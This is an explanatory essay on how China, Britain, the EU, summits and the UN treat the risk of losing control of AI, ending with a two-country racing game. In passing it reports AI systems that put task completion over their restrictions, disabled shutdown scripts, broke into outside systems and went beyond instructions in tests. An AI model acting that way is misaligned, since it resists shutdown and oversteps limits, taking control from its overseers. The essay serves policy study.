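Fangcun, a Chinese AI safety company, tested version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model that autumn. It found large safety improvements over earlier versions, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over following its restrictions. In the November Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, chief executive Li Xiaojian said the test hadn't revealed problems specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, raised the issue of recursive self-improvement and said that supervision may need to cover how developers build AI as well as how people use it. Fangcun also has an interest in giving such warnings, because it would benefit from more demand for independent testing.

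Chinese executives have reason to choose their words carefully, because most new AI models for the public must pass government tests before release. A chief executive who said that his next model might kill everyone could give officials a reason to block it. Zhang Peng of z.AI nevertheless signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The engineers Lin interviewed saw loss of control as an American problem for now, a position close to Xu's, which suggests that caution towards the government is not the only reason for the companies' silence.

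### Scientists

Some of China's best-known computer scientists are as worried as their Western colleagues. In June 2025 Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned that large models "will deceive people" once they become intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and said in 2024 that a superintelligence would see people the way people see ants. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

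MIRI collected these statements too. It cites Global Times for Zeng's speech to the Security Council, so a Chinese scientist can evidently discuss extinction in the official press.

Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the search company Baidu, is known in this debate mainly for signing statements, including declarations of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. His signatures show that he accepts the texts, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

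The Dialogues have produced the most specific demands that Chinese scientists have signed. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated research and regulation. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. They also ruled out systems that deceive their makers, carry out serious cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims.

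The Beijing red line on self-improvement is stricter than anything in TC260's preface two and a half years later, in which the committee asks only for vigilance about self-improvement. The statements address governments in general, so a Chinese participant can sign them without criticising the Chinese government.

These scientists work inside the Chinese system. Yao and Zeng, for instance, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the association's launch to February 2025 and sees it as important evidence that discussion of catastrophic risks in China has become more concrete. MIRI dates the launch to June. The scientists' official standing gives them access to decision-makers but also a reason not to attack government policy.

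Other senior scientists reject a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears should not lead to restrictions that hold back AI, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and markets should determine the pace, and advised people to ignore influential figures who pursue their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reported in December. He also described AI as a system that people engineered, not a force of nature beyond their control.

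Gao's one exception was for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design, which he would restrict. Yudkowsky and Soares would apply that exception to any superintelligence built with present methods, but Gao evidently thinks engineers can identify such systems and restrict them one at a time. His view resembles the normal-technology view, while Yao and Zeng are closer to the pacing and halt advocates.

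### Students at two universities

There is little evidence about what ordinary Chinese people think of the risk of extinction from AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* covers 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, who answered in April 2024. Of them, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and 7.49% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits.

The table sets some of their answers beside American polls that the Jamestown Foundation cites, by YouGov, Rethink Priorities and Harris-MITRE.

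| Subject | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing large AI systems for six months or more | 35% for, 43% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov, 2023) |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% worried | 44% thought extinction likely (YouGov, 2023) |
| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% expected it | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |
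| AI's effects on their daily lives | 49% had little or no worry | 72% had little or no worry (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 82% for (Harris-MITRE, 2022) |

The students were less worried than Americans about extinction but apparently more worried about AI's effect on their daily lives. They were also slightly more in favour of regulation, despite being very optimistic about AI. The comparison is rough, because the American polls are at least a year older and cover all adults rather than students at two elite universities.

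The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last in a nearly identical question. But when the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These answers are compatible, since someone can consider extinction the worst thing AI might do and still think it very unlikely.

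Most of the students (60.7%) disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while about 26% agreed. The Jamestown Foundation warns that this answer and the one on regulation both match the Chinese government's preferences. Respondents were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have worried that the authorities could identify them. But 35% supported a worldwide pause on AI, a technology their government promotes, which suggests that many felt free to disagree with the government.

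The students volunteered through online forums at their universities, so their answers can't be generalized to the wider Chinese public. Another survey, by a Beijing research centre that Zeng runs, found that 27.4% of its Chinese respondents would pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 and 5.65% would pause all research on large models. If nobody chose both, about a third wanted some kind of pause, similar to the share among the students. About 91% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services.

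### What China regulates instead

China rejects a slowdown in AI but has binding rules on it, few of which concern extinction. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US* that policymakers worry more about political and social harm, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give unwelcome answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and people who become dependent on chatbots. Companies must register most new AI models for the public, put them through a series of tests, and label AI-generated content.

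Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West Did Not Understand About AI Safety in China"), explains that 2023 rules require AI products to respect core socialist values, and that the state's review mainly checks whether a model meets its censorship requirements. A test that can reveal that a chatbot discusses Tiananmen Square would not reveal that the same model can disable its own shutdown script.

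Some rules protect users rather than the party. Companion chatbots can draw people into self-harm or suicide, and a new regulation on them worried companies so much that some withdrew their AI agents from app stores. In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. According to Sacks, regulators often respond to domestic events. When Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan, for instance, protests by taxi drivers got the leadership's attention.

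China's rules on AI agents are its closest to the American debate. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and wanted users to keep the final say over agents' decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

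Chinese standards let AI developers hire third parties to assess their models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Unlike Amodei, China has not proposed permanent outside evaluators inside AI companies. The state can delay products. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, and released many of them after the rules took effect that August. But the companies could keep training new models in the meantime, so such rules protect the public from finished products but not from a model that escapes during testing.

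### How official concern changed during 2026

Chinese officials raised the risk of losing control of AI more often and in more detail as 2026 went on. The table lists the main statements, drawn from CNA, Xi, TC260 and Sacks.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Danger named |
|---|---|---|
| May | Internet regulator and two other agencies | Agents that operate out of control |
| 17 July | Xi Jinping | AI that escapes human control |
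| 1 September | Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator | Frontier models that leave their test environment and attack real systems |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Attacks on Chinese infrastructure with American models |
| 14 September | TC260 | AI progress that accelerates itself, and models that resist shutdown |
| September | A report linked to the internet regulator | Catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and attacks on infrastructure |

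Unlike the others, Chen Yixin warned about foreigners using AI against China, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In an article that month he also accused hostile forces of using AI for "cognitive war", by which he meant spreading political rumours and stirring up confrontation. Such concerns are a reason to defend China against American models, but not an obvious reason to slow the development of Chinese ones.

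Before 2026, Chinese officials were already worried about losing control of AI. CNA reports that the first version of the framework, from September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second version, a year later, added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A researcher named Wang told China Daily in November 2025 that the additions brought humanity's long-term survival within the scope of AI safety governance.

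In 2026 China's president took up the subject, and officials began to cite what models had reportedly done, as well as what future models might do. Chan sees "some, limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers more seriously. He notes that state media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely, and that a senior cybersecurity official has warned of "extreme loss of control". In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said that China was speeding up research for a broader AI law, The Straits Times reported.

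Timing may explain part of the apparent rise. Reporters questioned the foreign ministry in September because Americans had just issued their own warnings. Not all government advisers had changed their position by December, when the press reported Gao's speech.

### Why the debate is quieter than the American one

According to Chan, Chinese companies have limited access to computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe that "takeoff", the point at which self-improving AI accelerates beyond human control, is still far off. They see no reason to slow down yet, and they want to catch up with the Americans. This account fits what Xu said and what Lin heard from engineers. It would also explain why official concern grew in a year when models improved quickly.

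Chan's explanation fits some other evidence less well. In June, the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* described Chinese developers as pursuing self-improving AI to close the gap. This doesn't contradict Chan, since they could pursue it while thinking success is distant. But Chan believes that policymakers share the companies' outlook, whereas TC260 writes that AI already shows the self-accelerating trend. His explanation therefore seems stronger for companies than for regulators.

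Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by choosing to "pull the plug", black out the internet and arrest those responsible. According to minval.az, which summarises her report in Russian, a government that can cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones may find it hard to believe that software threatens it. Xi's call for early warning and emergency response fits this view, since both assume that the authorities will still be able to intervene.

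But the authorities can switch off an AI system only if they find it in time and can reach every place it runs. Chinese police can't raid a data centre in Virginia or Frankfurt. TC260's examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts and broke into outside systems. So at least some officials know that switching AI off may not be simple, even if the party as a whole remains confident.

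**Attitudes to technology.** Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, pointed to a Chinese tradition that treats people as part of nature and emphasises unity between heaven and humanity. In this view, AI also comes from nature, so people see it as something to live alongside. Western stories like *Frankenstein*, in which a creature turns on its maker, seem foreign to Chinese researchers, according to minval.az.

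The low level of worry in Japanese and South Korean polls gives some support to a regional explanation, though those countries have other things in common with China besides philosophy. Culture is a poor explanation for what experts believe. Yao and Zeng fear superintelligence, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia were more worried than the rest. An ancient tradition also could not explain why officials became more concerned within a single year.

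*L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, by Hall, Pan and Baptista, reports that Chinese researchers and state media have argued that a slowdown would help American companies keep their lead. Some people in the technology industry call the warnings about AI a "marketing of fear", according to minval.az. The suspicion of American motives has some basis, because the United States already restricts the chips China can buy, and Amodei's plan starts with an agreement among companies in democracies.

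Suspicion explains the hostile reception of Amodei's essay better than it explains why there was little public debate about AI risk in China before it. The Tsinghua and Peking students were already relaxed about extinction in 2024, more than two years before he proposed his plan. American critics also distrust the companies' motives, and their suspicion has made the American debate louder. It is also possible to distrust the people warning of a danger and still prepare for it, as Beijing seems to be doing.

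**Limits on public speech.** Researchers can warn of extinction in a state newspaper, but organising people around the issue could be much harder. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2013 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which found that Chinese censors often let people criticise the government but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. Chan likewise says Beijing fears AI could set off a mass movement. If censors make the same distinction with AI, a professor could publish an essay on superintelligence, but a petition against DeepSeek or a march outside its offices would be risky.

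American campaigners rely on such methods, including open letters, protests and resignations announced to millions of people. Limits on speech could therefore keep the Chinese debate small even if many engineers were privately worried. But these limits don't explain why the engineers who spoke to Lin sounded mostly indifferent, unless they were also being careful with a foreign journalist. Anonymous surveys of staff at Chinese AI companies would help distinguish indifference from caution, particularly if they used list experiments.

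## How Europe, Britain and other countries treat the question

Most governments must decide how to handle AI that American or Chinese companies build. British politicians argue about losing control of AI in much the same terms as Americans do. The European Union's rules address loss of control, although European leaders put at least as much effort into depending less on foreign suppliers. Indian officials and many authors from lower-income countries care more about who gets to use AI, who does the work behind it and who owns it.

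### Britain since Bletchley

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Fear of superintelligence was one openly acknowledged reason for holding it. James W. Phillips, a former government adviser, wrote in The Spectator a week before the summit that researchers at AI companies thought superintelligence was much closer than the public had heard, and that some were frightened by it. Sunak quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech before the summit, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

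Critics thought he had the wrong priorities. Two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, called the emphasis on existential risk "expedient but misguided" (Woollacott, *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*). A House of Lords committee on large language models gave existential risk seven of the 259 paragraphs in its 2024 report. A peer who wanted more attention to it complained that the committee evidently "did not take that risk all that seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*).

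The AI Security Institute, which grew out of the summit, has used stronger language than most ministers. In December 2025 it warned that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (quoted in Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). A peer quoted this in the House of Lords in January 2026, along with a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that may evade human oversight (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). Another speaker, who had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years, was optimistic about the technology's potential but increasingly alarmed about its direction, especially in defence (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

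The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses, published a report on AI on 14 September 2026. Most of it concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge AI decisions about them. But the committee also recommended a ban on developing very powerful systems, including superintelligence, that may be able to escape human control. It wants a law requiring developers to submit such models to the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee listed harm that spreads beyond human control among the risks, and gave the July attack by OpenAI's agents as the example (Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*).

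The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what to prohibit, but leaves out superintelligence. The committee had considered it. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, was a witness in December 2025 (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025)). In February, members asked the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft about existential risk, in a session that also covered child safety and Britain's independence in AI (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). The government's deadline for a response passed without any commitments (Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*).

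### A British bill to ban superintelligence

The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had already introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)).

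This differs from the usual definition, which is based on mental ability rather than damage. An AI agent that was excellent at hacking but poor at biology might qualify if it could disable the police's computers. That makes the definition easier to apply to the incidents of summer 2026, but a ban based on it could also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly 5% of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*), so Sobel's is mainly a way to put pressure on ministers.

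Lawmakers in the United States have a similar bill, which *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats as part of the same push. The British campaign did not come from the United States. ControlAI, which runs it, is based in London and has taken it to other countries, sometimes hastily. Its *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for the protection of Germans but then says that "Canada should negotiate" a ban, wording evidently reused from another version. The statement lists only one supporter.

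Some British supporters of a ban argue for it on national security grounds. A guest author for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argued that Britain should first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states, because no state gains from a technology that could take away its sovereignty and "extinguish humanity". The author treats extinction as one more reason for a government to protect its own authority.

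### How the prime minister changed his emphasis

Ministers were much calmer in early September. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. He warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them, but did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government still couldn't agree in October on how far new rules should go or which risks they should address.

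On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham. Its staff believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They had no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. This is compatible with what Narayan had told Parliament, because good security might have contained the agents of July 2026 and still fail against their successors.

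Burnham told a committee of MPs the next day that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
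- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

These come from 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They resemble Amodei's first step, outside evaluation, more than his speed limits, because none of them would directly slow the training of a new model. The release names recursive self-improvement as the danger but doesn't mention extinction.

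A cyberattack at home seems to have affected Burnham more than the American warnings of September. The week before he spoke, an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times view that AI had been a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. Narayan advised the public that week to open a second bank account in case of further attacks. A second account would help during a cyberattack but has no bearing on human extinction, so the government was probably more worried about services failing than its prime minister's language about control implied.

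By December, the British government was asking for more international control of AI than the American government was. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted Burnham's speech with Trump's dismissal of guardrails, and noted that the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about an eighth of its budget.

### The European Union's legal definition

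The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which people can use for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Developers face extra duties if a model poses *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The effect on the market can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

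Officials can't measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the EU's AI Act uses computing power as a first test. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would pass that mark in under twelve days. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

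The EU's AI Act addresses loss of control in an explanatory passage, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase governments had used at Bletchley, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. But when the passage describes a chain reaction of harm, the most it mentions being affected is an entire city, field of activity or community. Extinction would fall within the Act's definition of systemic risk, though the text doesn't require regulators to believe that AI could cause it.

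The code of practice that followed in July 2025 is more specific. Developers who sign it agree to assess four systemic risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last category includes models that deceive people or seek power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

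European regulators can ask an American company about loss of control without anyone settling how likely it is. Both sceptics and worried people can accept that a developer should check. The weakness of this approach is that a regulator in Brussels may not learn of trouble during a company's internal tests soon enough to act.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

European leaders also worry that Europe will have no say over AI because it buys the technology from elsewhere. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that American developers had built about 70% of foundation models since 2017. Three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider had 2%. He attributed Europe's weak position partly to heavy regulation.

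The two concerns can conflict. For now the 10²⁵ threshold applies mostly to American models, but a European developer that caught up would take on the same duties. France, Germany and Italy raised this kind of objection in November 2023, when they proposed that foundation model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

France has made the strongest case for speed. In 2024 a government commission whose members included LeCun and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, recommended that the state invest €5 billion a year in AI for five years. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment, promoted France's nuclear electricity to data centre developers and promised simpler European rules. Unlike Andreessen, who wants speed because he expects AI to save lives, Macron argues mainly from sovereignty. In his view, a country that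 builds no AI will live under rules and prices that others set.

Officials have paid more attention to how Chinese suppliers handle personal data than to loss of control over their AI. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot because it considered the company's explanation of how it used Italians' data completely inadequate. The decision did not depend on whether DeepSeek's model could harm anyone.

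### Four summits, from catastrophe to access

The Bletchley meeting was the first in a series, with later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The table compares how governments described the worst risks in each summit's joint text. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which covered risk in more detail than the leaders' declaration. The New Delhi entry draws on the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

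| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Worst harm described | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe risks" | AI that evades oversight or copies itself without permission |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India, without the United States and Britain | None | None |
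| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, China and Britain | None | None |

By the Paris summit, the declarations no longer mentioned catastrophe, and none of the four texts mentions extinction. The governments at Paris did praise the earlier summits for their work on safety. In New Delhi, they agreed on a text without the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". Its short passage on secure and trustworthy AI recommends voluntary measures led by industry, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the whole declaration.

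One explanation is that more governments had to agree. New Delhi had three times as many endorsers as Bletchley, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a slightly higher total of 91. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel. Countries with so little in common can agree that AI should help farmers and hospitals more easily than they can agree on who should inspect AI laboratories.

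The American government had also changed. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States refused to sign the joint statement, though it contained little about danger. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The debate over extinction may be an American one, but the American government has done a good deal to keep it out of international agreements.

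The hosts' priorities mattered too. New Delhi was the first of these summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and India organised it around development. Scientists working alongside the summits still wrote about catastrophe. Transformer cites the latest International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, as describing scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

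Summit texts are poor evidence of what people in a country think, or even of what its government knows. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration two months after its institute had warned of irreversible loss of control. It had refused to sign the Paris text partly because it thought the text did not sufficiently address national security, so a refusal to sign can reflect greater concern. Diplomats also negotiate a single position for each country, which hides dissent like that of Sobel and his 70 colleagues. The United States approved a text without the word "risk" while half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI.

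### Access, labour and power

In the New Delhi declaration, governments present exclusion from AI as the main thing to avoid. They call affordable internet connections and computing a precondition for using AI, and want every country to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy" it for its own citizens. They support open-source applications, which anyone can adapt, and energy-efficient systems, because cheaper AI would reach more people. They also take note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

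Wider access to AI is hard to reconcile with some safety proposals. A hospital in Nairobi can run an open model without asking an American company, but so can a criminal. Restricting the spread of powerful models to reduce the risk of catastrophe would let the countries that already have them keep their lead. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would not restrict today's safe applications, but it would still put a government that hopes to build its own frontier model at a disadvantage.

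Many researchers from these regions are less enthusiastic about AI than their governments are. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology companies seek to dominate as the old colonial powers did, but with algorithms instead of force. She wrote that AI made in the West often doesn't fit African problems, holds back local products, and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. On this view, wider access to AI could make these problems worse if it only brings more imports.

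Paola Ricaurte, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, used the phrase "violence at scale" in a 2022 article on ethics for the majority world, meaning the countries where most people live. She described three linked processes: companies extract data from people, algorithms then govern what those people can do, and automation lets the companies avoid responsibility for the results. The danger she describes comes from who controls the systems and who has to live with them, and does not depend on superintelligence.

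In India, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers and activists for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). They found that data often misrepresented people because of poverty and unequal access to technology, that developers applied lower standards to Indian users, and that AI inspired "unquestioning aspiration". The last finding suggests another reason why polls may show little worry in India, which is that people associate AI with progress but have had little chance to judge it.

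Workers have also raised the labour argument themselves. OpenAI's contractor in Kenya paid people less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to help train ChatGPT to avoid such text. In July 2023 some of them petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate, saying that the work had damaged their mental health. They complained about pay, psychological care and a foreign company's responsibility for people it never formally employed.

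The three academic works predate ChatGPT, so they aren't replies to the warnings about extinction that followed. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every criticism in them and answer that a superintelligence would kill Kenyans and Mexicans along with everyone else. But people in lower-income countries have a practical reason to put other problems first. A Kenyan politician could take extinction seriously and still spend all their time on wages, because they can change labour law or decide which software the government buys but have almost no influence over what a company in San Francisco trains next.

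### When an American system fails abroad

Incidents have made it harder for other countries to leave the question of AI risk to Americans. In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary hearing considered an OpenAI agent's access to files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Access to medical records raises privacy and liability questions that any health minister would recognise, regardless of their views on superintelligence. The case therefore connects the fear of uncontrolled agents with the ordinary harms that critics focused on the present want regulators to address.

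The company involved is American, which limits what a foreign parliament can do. Australian politicians can question its staff and change Australian law, but they can't supervise how it trains and tests its agents in California. British MPs face the same limit. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to urge that the United Nations intervene. Britain's government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI, which, according to Mondaq, could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it.

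Such failures have happened in Britain as well as the United States. Narayan told Parliament that an agent at the AI Security Institute went beyond its instructions during a test for which staff had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

### The United Nations

Two senior UN officials joined the debate in September 2026, shortly after the American resignations and essays. One of them, Secretary-General António Guterres, said that the world could not afford a race to the bottom on AI safety, according to the Polish news site Interia. He asked governments to listen especially to the people on the front line of AI development. Most of these people work for American companies, so his appeal drew part of its authority from the American debate.

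Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned its Human Rights Council that AI might become an existential risk. He wanted the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines for the technology. He also complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* reported. Birhane and Ricaurte had objected to the same concentration of power without mentioning extinction. Türk sees the two dangers as connected because the few people who control the technology also decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

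## The argument that slowing down would hand China the lead

British MPs and UN officials can ask for limits on frontier AI, but most of the companies that would have to observe them are American. A common American objection is that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. This rivalry argument has three premises:

1. China will not slow down.
2. A Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the extra risk of building AI quickly.
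3. American restraint would change neither of these facts.

Someone who accepts all three can believe that AI is very dangerous and still want the United States to go faster. Andreessen's argument, by contrast, depends on the danger being small. The China argument also assumes that slowing down would end America's lead, though people often leave this unstated. A country that is twelve months ahead and pauses for four months would still be eight months ahead.

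### From a commission's warning to Trump's refusal

The argument predates the current alarm about AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Weeks later the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

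In November 2024 another body that advises Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

These texts mostly argued for spending money or blocking exports. In September 2026, proponents of the argument instead had to answer the head of a leading American company, who was asking for a slower pace. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But he has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm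 channel’* (2026). If he believes that, he has little need for the rivalry argument, because he would see no such danger to weigh against a Chinese lead.

### A two-country game

A small game shows how the argument works when the danger is real. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

In a simple model, the United States and China each choose whether to race to develop AI or go slowly. If no catastrophe happens, the result is worth 6 to each country when both go slowly and 5 to each when both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each country that races adds an independent probability *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore 1 − *p* if one country races and (1 − *p*)² if both do.

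| What happens | Expected value to a country | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 8(1 − p) | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Only its rival races | 2(1 − p) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both race | 5(1 − p)² | 4.05 | 1.8 |

If China goes slowly, the United States gets 8(1 − p) by racing and 6 by going slowly, so racing is better when p is below 0.25. If China races, the United States gets 5(1 − p)² by racing and 2(1 − p) by going slowly, so racing is better when p is below 0.6. The calculations are the same for China.

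When both countries put p below 0.25, each does best by racing whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than if they had both gone slowly, a situation called a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.25 and 0.6, each does best by copying the other. Both racing and both going slowly are then stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, and the main problem is trust. Above 0.6, each does best by going slowly even if its rival races.

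Now suppose the two countries disagree about the danger. The United States believes p is 0.4, China believes it is 0.1, and each knows the other's estimate. China will race because, by its own estimate, racing gets it 7.2 instead of 6 if the United States goes slowly, and 4.05 instead of 1.8 if the United States races. The United States can predict this, so it races too, because racing gets it 1.8 and going slowly gets it 1.2. It races even though it believes the chance of catastrophe is 64% with two racers and 40% with one. It would much prefer that both went slowly, which is worth 6.

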